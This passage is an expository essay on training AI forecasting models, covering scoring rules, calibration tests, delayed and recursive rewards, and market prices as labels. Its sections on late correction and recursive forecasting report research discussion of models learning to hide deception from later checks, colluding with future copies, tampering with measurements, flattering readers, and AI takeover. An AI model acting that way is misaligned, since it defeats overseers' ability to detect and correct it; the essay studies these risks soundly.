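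Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. Some forecasters do choose their entries to win a prize. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, told the organizers that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

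A longer contest averages out luck but doesn't always solve the problem. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, found that a forecaster who is far ahead can have the opposite incentive, to move her forecasts toward everyone else's. In their example, one forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the others know nothing and say about 50%. With 32 or more events, she improves her chance of winning by saying 30% or 70%, halfway toward the others. Her average score gets worse but varies less, which protects her lead. They also found that two contestants will be roughly truthful if both have a real chance of winning and are unsure enough about the events and each other's forecasts.

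Choosing the top model on a leaderboard also rewards rank, even if none of the models was trained to win. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who would win the presidential election. As an extreme case, suppose 100 questions all resolve yes if one party wins and no if the other does, and each party has an even chance. A model that says 50% to everything scores 0.25, where lower is better. A model that treats one party's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. But if the leaderboard includes such models for both parties, one of them will always finish first. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found in simulations that the winner of a large tournament may well not be among the most accurate forecasters.

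For contests between people, Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery. They prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make the truth strictly the best report, but a lottery can if each entrant's chance of winning depends properly on their score. With two entrants, one such formula is:

chance of winning = ½ + ½ × (own score − rival's score)

The score here is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% has, by her own estimate, a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 48.5% chance if she reports 100%. But on a single event, a much better forecaster has only a slightly better chance of the prize. For many independent events, the researchers propose running a separate lottery on each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost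 certain to win.

A developer choosing between models can't assume that the outcomes of forecast questions are independent, since one election can affect hundreds of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that a single surprise can't decide the results in every period. A model that scored well because its extreme forecasts about the 2024 election happened to be right would then need similar luck with other events.

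### Choosing which questions to answer

An average score can also reward a forecaster for avoiding hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should answer only questions with a probability below p or above 1 − p to improve that average. Someone averaging 0.09, for example, should skip everything between 10% and 90%. Even if they knew that an event's chance was exactly 40%, their expected score for forecasting it would be 0.24, which would make their average worse.

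To account for differences in question difficulty, evaluators usually compare forecasters on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the question's average score from each forecaster's score and divides the result by the standard deviation among forecasters. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench adjusts each score for the question's estimated difficulty.

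Relative scores can create a new incentive to copy other forecasters. Suppose two forecasters give an event 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about it, states their average, 40%. If the event happens, the third forecaster scores 0.36 and the other two average 0.40, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.16 and 0.20. The copier does 0.04 better either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average can never do worse than the others' average score, so a platform that adds up relative scores rewards people for copying on every question.

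In training, the developer chooses the questions, and the model can't improve its record by skipping hard ones if unusable answers earn a low enough reward. In Thinking Machines' training recipe, an unusable answer earns 0, while always saying 50% earns 0.75.

Even under a proper scoring rule, the developer's choice of questions can distort the forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasts of simulated worlds, shows how. Suppose a type of event happens in 10% of all worlds, but the test deliberately selects worlds so that their true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who can't distinguish the worlds and correctly says 10% would score worse than one who always says 50%. Training on this selection would teach the model that the event is far more common than it is. Selecting questions by information the forecaster also receives, such as the type of event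 or the forecast horizon, doesn't have this effect.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Developers often report calibration alongside the Brier score, but good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) compares two forecasts for a place where it rains every other day. One alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, and the other is 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

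A forecast can be more informative but worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is elected. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favorites wins instead of one in ten. Yet the second forecaster has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

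*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee good calibration in the long run. The paper models forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a predictable rule, Nature can ruin the calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing partly at random. Roughly, the method finds two neighboring probabilities, one that has been too low so far and one that has been too high, and picks between them at random so that the expected errors cancel whether or not it rains.

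Alvaro Sandroni extended this in 2003 to a much wider class of tests. Suppose a test has rules fixed in advance, uses only one forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes over a limited period, and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities. Then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it almost always by randomizing their forecasts. Wojciech Olszewski's 2015 survey of this research covers where such results hold and where they fail.

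It is more practical to compare forecasters by a proper score than to ask whether one of them passes a calibration test. An ignorant forecaster can pass such a test by randomizing, but can't match the Brier score of someone who knows when it will rain. So although the drop in calibration error that Afifi and colleagues achieved is useful, it doesn't show that their model learned anything new about the events. A developer who rewarded calibration alone could end up with a model whose forecasts reflect little more than how often such questions resolve yes.

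### No score before the outcome

None of these repairs makes the outcome arrive sooner. On 3 August, a developer can't yet grade a forecast of the Iowa Senate race, because every proper scoring rule uses both the forecast probability p and the outcome o, and o is still unknown.

The developer could replace o with a reward model's estimate of Turek's chances and get a reward immediately. But as with simulated elections, the highest-scoring forecast would then be the one that matches the substitute, even if the evidence supports a different forecast.

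## Waiting for the outcome and grading against later forecasts

A developer who can't grade the Iowa forecast in August can save it and grade it in November. This *live delayed scoring* doesn't require a judge of plausibility or a supply of old questions. But the model will have changed by November, and a few hundred outcomes provide little evidence about who forecasts better.

### Saving a forecast until November

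On 3 August, the training software saves the question and its resolution rule, everything the model read, the model's answer, and the probability the model gave each token in that answer. After the election, the software fills in the reward, as Han and colleagues' system does after a single day.

A longer delay doesn't have to stop training. If the developer asks 32 new questions every day, the first rewards arrive in early November, and another batch arrives each day after that. But each batch rewards answers the model wrote three months earlier, and the model may no longer write answers like them.

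The usual correction multiplies the effect of each reward by the probability that the current model would write the answer, divided by the probability that the old model would. For a long answer, this ratio can become extremely small or large. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and the current model is 1% less likely to produce each of them, the ratio is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, and the reward has almost no effect. If the current model is 1% more likely to produce each token, the ratio is about 21,000, and this answer outweighs the rest of the batch. Training software usually caps the ratio, which keeps one answer from dominating the batch but doesn't make the old answer more relevant.

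Discarding the saved answer and keeping the question is often better. In November, the developer can give the current model the material saved in August, ask the question again and grade the new answer immediately. This form of replay doesn't need the unreliable date filters, because the software saved the evidence in August. But the current model gets no practice at searching, since it works from what the old model found. The question is useless if the developer has since switched to a model whose training text includes the election result.

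Waiting is even less practical for longer tasks. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* points out that there isn't enough time to train a model on many year-long attempts to maximize a company's profit.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose each event in a set has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 50% every time and another says 60%. The first always scores 0.25. The second scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.26. The first forecaster is ahead by 0.01 on average, but on any single question is either ahead by 0.11 or behind by 0.09, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1.

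Averaging over n independent questions shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1/√n. For the true difference to be twice as large as this remaining noise, the developer needs:

n = (2 × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 400

Even with 400 questions, the measured difference would pass that threshold only about half the time. Passing it four times in five would take about 800 questions. Detecting a smaller error takes more questions, and the 400 rises to 1,600 if the worse forecaster says 55% instead of 60%. The Metaculus spring tournament had 297 questions in total after annulments.

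Questions that depend on the same events, such as those about races on one election night, provide less evidence than independent ones. If 400 questions come in groups of 20, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the set provides about as much evidence as 60 independent questions.

Training can make progress without settling each comparison, but a developer needs hundreds of fresh results to check whether last month's training helped. With live three-month questions, that check takes three months, and by then the developer has probably made several more changes that also need checking.

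### When the delays keep growing

Learning is slow but possible when the delay is fixed. It is harder when delays grow without limit, as they would for a developer who moved from one-month questions to one-year and then ten-year ones. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied this case in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They wanted to learn from smaller computations how to predict the outputs of ones too large to run, but their main results apply to any forecasts whose feedback arrives later and later.

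They imagine a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. The forecasters learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%. A "gambler" says 100% heads every time. Here are the total Brier penalties for one possible run.

| Coin | Predictions | Result | Total for always saying 50% | Total for the gambler |
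|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | Tails | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | Heads | 27.75 | 11 |
| 4 | 1,000 | Tails | 277.75 | 1,011 |

The third coin gives the gambler a large lead despite two earlier failures, because it accounts for more than nine tenths of all the predictions so far. The same happens whenever a new coin lands heads, so the gambler and the honest forecaster keep overtaking each other forever. If a second gambler always says tails, one of the two gamblers will look much better than the honest forecaster after every coin.

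A forecaster is *consistent* if its average penalty eventually comes close to that of the best forecaster in the group. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no forecaster can be consistent in this setting. A developer who selected forecasters by their total or average score would keep selecting lucky gamblers. Giving later predictions less weight fixes this example, but any given choice of weights fails on some series whose delays grow faster.

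Their solution is an algorithm called EvOp, which compares two forecasters only on a series of predictions in which each prediction is made after the previous one has resolved. In the coin example, that means counting one prediction per coin, so a gambler can no longer turn one lucky toss into a thousand successes. The main theorem applies when EvOp has access to a forecaster that gives the true probabilities on some set of questions, all of which eventually resolve. EvOp's penalties on those questions then converge to that forecaster's.

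The theorem guarantees little about speed. Garrabrant and colleagues bound the time needed, but they remark that calling the bound "weak" is an understatement. The theorem also guarantees nothing if every available forecaster is imperfect, as real ones are. The paper doesn't present EvOp as a practical algorithm.

Developers don't need to apply EvOp's rule strictly to three-month questions, which would allow only four comparisons a year and make collecting 400 take a century. The impossibility result doesn't cover a fixed three-month delay, and questions about unrelated subjects can count as nearly independent even if the model answers them on the same day. But the problem in the coin example could also affect large batches of long-range forecasts that all depend on one election or one recession.

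### Rewarding now and correcting later

A developer could also combine an early grade with a late one. The idea comes up in discussion of a 2022 scenario by Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, about a company that trains a powerful model using human feedback on many kinds of task. In an exchange with readers, Cotra described what the company would naively do when it learned that it had given the wrong reward:

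1. When the model acts, the company gives it a reward based on its best guess.
2. Weeks or months later, the company learns more about how good the action was.
3. It goes back, changes the reward and repeats the training update.

Suppose that in August the model writes two answers to the Iowa question. One is careful and gives Turek a 52% chance of winning, and the other is polished and gives him 20%. A reward model scores the careful answer 0.80 and the polished one 0.95, so training favors the polished one. Turek wins in November. The outcome grades, calculated as 1 minus the Brier score, are 0.77 for the careful answer and 0.36 for the polished one, so the correction reverses their order.

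Repeating the update properly would require restoring the August weights, changing the two rewards, and redoing all the training since then. Applying the difference between the old and new rewards as an extra update to the current model takes less compute, but it has the same problem as any grade for a three-month-old answer. The plausibility grade had also already influenced the model before the updates between August and November, and the extra update doesn't undo the effects of those updates. If the developer released the model in September, users got the uncorrected version.

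Still, late correction has advantages. Training can run at full speed, the reward becomes more accurate as evidence comes in, and the model gets some practice at thinking ahead. Cotra also points out that late correction discourages a model from manipulating the person who gives the first grade, because a later, more careful check could take the reward away.

### What late correction might teach

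Paul Christiano raised the main objection in a comment on an essay. Suppose a company rewards a model for software that seems to work in the first hour, discovers weeks later that some of the results were misleading, and trains the model on those cases with a low reward. The model could learn not to mislead the company, or it could learn only to avoid misleading the company in ways that someone would later catch. Both lessons would have earned the same rewards so far, but the second gives the model a reason to care about what people will discover months from now.

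Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern. It could happen even if the company never trained on the bad cases. If 95% of models misbehaved whenever they could get away with it for an hour, and 5% behaved well because they had longer-term goals, a company that discarded every model it caught would keep the 5%.

A co-author of the essay replied that businesses would have to ignore this concern. A company deceived by its AI suffers much of the harm, just as it does with a dishonest employee, and hiding every trace of a deception is difficult even for a very capable system. Christiano agreed that the problem would probably affect profits and that things had a good chance of working out. But he worries about companies using more training to make visible problems go away, which they can usually do quickly.

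Cotra takes a similar view. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the scenario, a late penalty for misbehavior is one of the things a model with longer-term aims would try to avoid. Cotra expects an AI takeover eventually if developers keep training more powerful models this way, even if they test for unintended behavior and train it away. One reader of the scenario accepted that late corrections would make a model value things further in the future, but doubted that those things would be bad, because they might just be a longer-term version of making people happy.

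Late correction of the Iowa forecast is fairly safe from Christiano's objection, because a model forecasting a public event can avoid being caught in an error later only by being right, unless it can influence the event or the record of it. Advice on a police budget is much more exposed to the objection, because people will never check most of it and will correct only the errors they happen to notice.

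Carlsmith examines whether training with long delays gives models long-term goals. He defines an *episode* as the period whose consequences can affect the reward. Training on month-long episodes directly penalizes a model for ignoring consequences within the month, but it can't penalize the model for ignoring later ones. A model that openly gave up reward within the month for the sake of the distant future would score worse. So the basic argument against expecting goals that extend beyond the episode is just as strong for a month-long episode as for a five-minute one.

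Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences, and could more easily develop goals about those consequences. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition, which he admits he can't clearly justify, that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes.

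Rewarding a model earlier doesn't avoid the problem. A developer who can't wait three years may instead reward a model today for behavior that looks likely to make the company successful in three years. That also directs the model's attention to the distant future, and no episode length limits how far ahead it looks. Carlsmith adds that such judgments distinguish between goals less well than real results do. After three years, the developer could see whether the company's success had harmed other people, but today's grader can't, so training may reward a harmful long-term goal and a harmless one equally. A comment on *3 levels of threat obfuscation* makes a related argument about plans that people judge before they are carried out. Guessing a plan's real consequences helps a model predict how people will judge it, so training may teach the model to care about those consequences.

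The long-term-goals objection is therefore a weak reason to prefer plausibility grades to late outcomes. It is a better reason to prefer short-horizon questions.

### August predicts September

*Recursive forecasting*, which Arun proposed in April 2026, tries to get long-range forecasts while keeping every reward close to the answer that earned it. The essay gives a presidential election as the example, and the method works the same way for Iowa:

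1. On 3 August, the developer asks the model what it will forecast on 3 September about its 3 October forecast of the race.
2. On 3 September, the developer asks what the model will forecast on 3 October. That answer determines the reward for the August one.
3. On 3 October, the developer asks how likely Turek is to win. That answer determines the reward for the September one.
4. On 3 November, the result determines the reward for the October forecast.

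Here are some invented probabilities, with the squared difference as the penalty.

| Date | Forecast | Compared with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 55% | September's 70% | 0.0225 |
| 3 September | 70% | October's 60% | 0.01 |
| 3 October | 60% | Turek's win (100%) | 0.16 |

Only the last row uses the outcome. Every reward arrives within a month, so the method could work even on a model like Requiem, if that model optimizes only for grades it will receive soon.

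Later forecasts are also much less noisy than outcomes. In the earlier example, two forecasters give 50% and 60% to events with a true chance of 50%. If the developer compares them with later forecasts that average 50% and typically differ from 50% by 10 points, the difference between their penalties still averages 0.01. But its standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.02, so 16 independent questions are enough to tell the forecasters apart, instead of 400. This works only if the later forecasts are right on average. If they average 60%, the forecaster who gives 60% will score better on the same 16 questions, and just as clearly.

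### Comparison with temporal difference learning

The method closely resembles *temporal difference learning*, a family of reinforcement learning methods that adjust an estimate toward a later estimate instead of waiting for the final result. The standard formula is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) and V(s′) are the estimates in the current and next situations. The learning rate α determines how far each update moves the estimate, r is any reward received in between, and γ reduces the weight of future rewards. For the Iowa race, r is 0 before the election and γ is 1. With α at 0.1, the September forecast of 70% would move the August estimate from 55% to 56.5%.

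In temporal difference learning, information about the true result travels backward one step at a time. The October forecast has to become accurate before it is a useful target for the September forecast, and the September forecast has to become accurate before it is a useful target for August's. A program learning a game can play the same positions thousands of times, so the results eventually reach the earlier positions. But the 2026 Iowa race happens once, so whatever the model learns from it has to carry over to other questions.

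This matters for a run that ends on 30 August. With weekly steps, the model would forecast the Iowa race on 3, 10, 17 and 24 August, and each forecast after the first would provide the reward for the one before it. None of those rewards would depend on who won. The developer would need other questions in the run that resolved in August, so that the model learned to forecast accurately one week ahead. The Iowa chain could then build on that skill, if it carries over from one kind of question to another.

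Arun emphasizes that temporal difference learning is meant to make a model better at estimating, while recursive forecasting is mainly meant to get a model that can already forecast to do so honestly, by explaining to the model how it will earn its reward. Arun therefore hopes that recursive forecasting would work fairly well even before any training.

### Is honesty the best strategy?

The argument for honesty works backward from the election. In October, the model is graded on the outcome with a proper score, so it does best on average by stating its true belief. In September, it minimizes its average squared penalty by stating the average of the forecasts it might make in October. If those forecasts will be honest, their average equals the model's September probability that Turek will win. The same reasoning then applies to August.

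Suppose the August model predicts that the September forecast will be 70% if the polls are good and 40% if they are bad, and assigns each case a probability of 50%. Its best answer is 55%, which is also its honest estimate of Turek's chances. The penalty for that answer is 0.0225 in either case. Answering 65% to sound more decisive would raise the average penalty to 0.0325.

This argument is sound, but it depends on the later forecasts being good. If the September model estimates Turek's chance at 52% but predicts that the October model will rely on an unreliable poll and forecast 60%, it earns the most reward by answering 60%. Arun replies that the October model has an incentive to avoid any mistake that could be predicted, though this assumes that it is at least as good as the September model at spotting the mistake. That assumption is usually reasonable, since the later model has newer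 evidence and may have had more training. It could fail if the developer gave the October model a smaller research budget or replaced it with a cheaper model.

The argument also assumes that the model makes each forecast only to maximize that forecast's own reward. Suppose the August forecast was 55% and the September evidence supports 70%. If the September model were optimizing for both forecasts' scores, its best forecast would be 62.5%, halfway between the two, which minimizes the combined penalty. Forecasts would then lag behind the news. The training software can avoid encouraging this by giving the September model no credit for agreeing with the August forecast. But a model that already aimed for its other copies to earn high rewards could still do it. Arun mentions the risk of a model colluding with its future copies and is unsure how serious it would be.

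### How a small bias grows along the chain

A mistake in the October forecast carries back to the August forecast at the same size. Some biases grow instead, because every step adds to them. Arun gives the example of a model that is biased toward optimistic forecasts and predicts that its later copies will be too. Each copy includes the next one's predicted bias in its forecast and then adds its own.

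Arun models this by supposing that the model maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus for stating a higher probability. Write the bonus as b × p, where p is the stated probability and b is the strength of the bias, and let m be the forecast that the model expects next. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best answer under each score:

Brier score: p = m + b/2

Log score: p = m + b × p(1 − p)

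Under the Brier score, each step adds the same amount, so the bias grows linearly. If b is 0.04 and the true chance is 50%, the October forecast is 52%, September's is 54% and August's is 56%. Under the log score, each step multiplies the odds by roughly the same factor, so the bias grows exponentially until the probability nears 100%. If b is 0.2 and the true chance is 1%, the three forecasts are about 1.2%, 1.6% and 1.9%.

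Shorter steps bring rewards sooner but give the bias more chances to grow. With thirteen weekly steps instead of three monthly ones, and the same bias at each step, the first example would reach 76% and the second about 15%.

Arun expects training to correct much of this. If August's forecasts average two points higher than September's, training penalizes the difference like any other error, and a longer chain provides more such corrections. Bias is harder to correct in the last step, where forecasts are graded against outcomes. Detecting a two-point bias takes about 100 independent questions if the next forecast typically differs by 10 points, but about 2,500 if forecasts are compared with the outcomes of near coin-tosses. A bias that enters in October could therefore last a long time while all the earlier forecasts agreed with it almost perfectly.

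### What the model has to believe

The chain depends on its last reward, which must come from a real outcome. Otherwise the model could choose any number, so long as later copies chose the same one. So the developer must still control the rewards when the outcome arrives, and have a reliable record of what happened. Arun considers forecasts of an AI takeover, after which hostile AI systems might control the rewards. A model that expected this would give whatever answer those systems would reward. Arun suggests using the method mostly for events that will resolve well before any takeover, or for early warning signs of one. As with other methods, forecasts may also influence the events they predict, and models may tamper with measurements.

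The model also has to believe that the scoring will happen. If it suspects that it is being tested and that nobody will compare its August answer with the September one, it has no reason to forecast carefully and may write whatever it thinks a reader will like. Arun recommends that developers build a record of keeping their promises to models, which would also help with other agreements.

The reward may not have to be certain. If the model assigns a one-in-five chance to receiving it, and predicts no reward otherwise, the same forecast is still best, because every expected reward shrinks by the same factor. But if the model predicts a plausibility grade in the other four cases, polish again raises its expected reward.

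Finally, the method relies on a model's interest in its own reward, so it doesn't work on models with other motives. A model that valued pleasing its reader regardless of reward would still write the pleasing answer in August. Arun concedes that Requiem might be like this. Its behavior in the story fits either a desire for quick rewards or a habit of flattery, and recursive forecasting would help only if the cause were the desire for quick rewards. Actually training the model on the chain might weaken a habit of flattery, since accurate answers would earn more, but the developer would then need enough graded questions to change the model and could no longer rely on explaining the rules to it.

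Arun's essay reports no experiment, but a developer could run one without waiting by using questions that have already resolved. Ye and colleagues' training data would suit this because it has several forecast dates per event. The developer could train one copy of a model by grading every forecast on the outcome. For a second copy, the developer would grade only the last forecast before resolution on the outcome, and each earlier forecast on the next one. If the second copy's early forecasts were nearly as accurate as the first's, information about the outcome would have reached them through the later forecasts. The experiment would test the method as a way of training models, but would reveal little about whether a promise of future scoring can make an untrained model forecast honestly.

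## Market prices and other forecasters as the grade

A developer who wants to grade the Iowa forecast in August can use prediction markets instead of the model's own September forecast. Markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi publish probabilities for many elections every day, and anyone who thinks a probability is wrong can bet against it. Well-informed people therefore have a reason to correct a market's probability that they don't have with a reward model's rating.

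### How traders set a price

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to profit by buying at 50 cents, and enough such buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% can buy a "No" contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Trading stops when nobody expects to profit at the current price.

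On Kalshi, some traders post offers and others accept them, so there are two prices at any moment. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from May 2025, six days before the release of US inflation figures. A bet that monthly inflation would exceed 0.3% cost 32 cents, and a bet against it cost 72 cents, equivalent to selling the first bet for 28 cents. Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade. A developer collecting prices might do better with the midpoint, 30%.

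Even a busy market's price can differ from its traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by Charles Manski in which traders put all their money into whichever contract they prefer. At a price of p, their average belief could lie anywhere from p² to 2p − p², so a price of 60% is compatible with averages from 36% to 84%. Under other assumptions about how much people bet, the price equals the average, so we can't tell from theory alone whether prices are good probabilities.

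### A training run with prices as labels

To use a price as a reward, the developer puts the price m where the scoring rule has the outcome o. Levy trained small Qwen models this way on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. A web-searching model summarized the news on each question, and the model in training wrote 16 forecasts from the summary. The reward was the log score with the price in place of the outcome:

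reward = m × ln(p) + (1 − m) × ln(1 − p)

Here are the average rewards, where closer to zero is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | Not trained |

Even the smallest model ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger but now old model. Size made no clear difference after training, and Levy suspects that the short summaries limited all three models. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did. These figures measure agreement with Polymarket, so they don't show which model predicted the events best.

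Levy also tried training on real outcomes, but those models settled on 50% for every question. Levy blames the noise in single outcomes and tested this with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a model received a higher reward the closer it came to the correct answer. For another copy, the software treated the correct answer as a probability and randomly replaced it with 0 or 100, much as a forecast event either happens or doesn't. After 512 examples, the first copy solved about 75% of the problems and the second about 65%. A copy rewarded only for correct formatting solved about 67.5%.

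The comparison on real events is less fair to training on outcomes. The outcome runs used different questions and a different research tool from the price runs. They also used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec showed distorts forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. A price is the same number however the event turns out, so the division doesn't change the target. In a note from October 2026, Levy concedes that this weakens the outcome results, and several other teams have trained on outcomes successfully.

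*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the choice between market prices and outcomes as the reward as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Suppose a kind of event happens half the time, but traders consistently price it at 60%. The average of n independent outcomes typically misses the true rate by 0.5/√n, which is 10 percentage points when n is 25. The biased price is usually the better estimate with fewer than 25 such events, and the average outcome is better with many more. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulations, recommending prices for kinds of events with few precedents, such as presidential elections, and outcomes for common ones.

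### Nothing to gain by beating the market

On the day before the Iowa vote, Polymarket gave Turek 43%. Suppose a model had evidence that justified 52%. If the developer graded forecasts on the outcome, 52% would score better than 43% by an average of 0.09² = 0.0081 Brier points. Grading on the price would instead make 52% score worse by the same amount, so training would teach the model to match the price and ignore any evidence the price didn't reflect.

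That would waste skill, because models can improve on market prices. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies markets on whether someone will say a particular word at a public event, such as a company's earnings call. The researchers gave a language model the market's probability and told it to update that number using news and transcripts of earlier calls. A mixture of the market's probability and the model's was more accurate than the market's alone.

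One compromise is a label partway between the price and the outcome. With equal weights, the best forecast in the Iowa example is 47.5%, so the model gets half the benefit of its extra evidence. Lee and colleagues describe a scheme that counts a forecast as correct if it falls within 15 points of the price on the side of the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct. They also suggest giving the price less weight in markets with few participants.

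They also suggest showing the model the price as evidence and grading the forecast on the outcome. This rewards the model for using what the crowd knows and improving on it, but the developer again has to wait for the outcome. A September price could also grade an August forecast, since it reflects another month of news. This resembles Arun's proposed chain of forecasts, with traders in place of later copies of the model.

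### How accurate prices are

Bürgi and colleagues checked the prices of 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, starting up to ten days before each market closed. The average error shrank every day and dropped steeply on the last. But unlikely events were overpriced, a pattern called *favorite–longshot bias*. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money.

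This bias is much worse for gamblers than for a developer collecting labels. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, but a label taken from its price is only two percentage points too high. That error adds only 0.0004 to the average Brier score, though it would matter more in a disaster warning.

The Kalshi data only modestly support the usual view, given in Asterisk (2026), that more bettors make a market more accurate. Bürgi and colleagues split the contracts into five groups by the amount of money traded and found the bias in all of them. According to their fitted lines, a contract that closed at 5 cents won about 2.8% of the time in the least-traded group and 3.5% in the most-traded one. This comparison measures only one kind of error, and the study left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading.

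The horizon seems to matter more. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, and fitted this line to each group of trades:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the price

If a is about zero, a slope b above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing. Le's results also differ a lot by topic.

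| Topic on Kalshi | Last hour | One week to one month | Over one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Le calculates that a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before resolution has about an 83% chance of paying out. A model trained on raw prices from either Polymarket or Kalshi would therefore learn to be underconfident about politics. The developer could correct prices with Le's formula before using them as labels. But the slopes come from markets that have resolved, so they provide little evidence about questions that are years away. Le also estimates that roughly half of the variation between groups is noise.

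### Why a five-year price can stay wrong

A trader who corrects a long-dated price has to leave money in the market until the event resolves or someone else buys the contract. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within five years, the market pays no interest on stakes, and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to 1.05⁵ = $1.276 over that time.

- A Yes contract at price p has an expected payout of 2 cents. Buying it beats the other investment only if p × 1.276 is below 0.02, which means a price below about 1.6%.
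- A No contract costs 1 − p and has an expected payout of 98 cents. Buying it is better only if (1 − p) × 1.276 is below 0.98, which means a price above about 23%.

At any price in between, someone who knows the true probability cannot trade profitably. The price could stay at 20% for years, and a model trained on it would learn a probability ten times too high.

If q is the true probability and G is the growth of a dollar elsewhere, the range without a profitable trade is:

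q/G to 1 − (1 − q)/G

The width of the range is 1 − 1/G, whatever the event's probability. It is about 22 points for five years but only 1.2 points for three months, so an August price for the Iowa race would be distorted only slightly. The middle of the range is closer to 50% than the true probability is. For the 2% event, it is 12.4%. This could explain some of the compression that Le found at long horizons. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen that attributes a similar bias on another market, InTrade, to the delay in payment.

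A trader can sell early, so correcting a price doesn't always take five years. But an early sale makes a profit only if other traders move the price first, and they face the same cost.

Interest on stakes narrows the range. Kalshi pays interest on both cash and open positions, at a rate that follows the Federal Reserve's. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a blog post by the founder of a trading-tools company, gives the rate as 3.25%. Polymarket offers 4%, but its help page lists only 13 eligible events, including the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027. Both rates can change. Here is the range for the 2% event if they and the price stay constant and the interest compounds.

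| Interest on the stake | No profitable trade between |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% and 23% |
| 3.25% | 1.8% and 11% |
| 4% | 1.9% and 7.5% |

A Quantcha post gives a real example of this problem. About nine months before the next Super Bowl, Polymarket gave the Seattle Seahawks a 10.5% chance of winning it and Kalshi gave them 8.5%. If Kalshi was right, a No contract that cost 89.5 cents on Polymarket was worth 91.5 cents on average, a gain of 2 cents. But the same money would have earned about 2.9 cents over nine months at 4.384%, the post's safe rate of return. Polymarket paid no interest on that market, so a trader could expect to earn less by correcting its price than by investing the money safely.

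Borrowing might also help traders correct market prices, because they would need less of their own money, though they would still have to pay for the loan. In September, Hoffman (2026) reported in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* that Kalshi would allow borrowing for some bets.

### Manipulated prices and disputed outcomes

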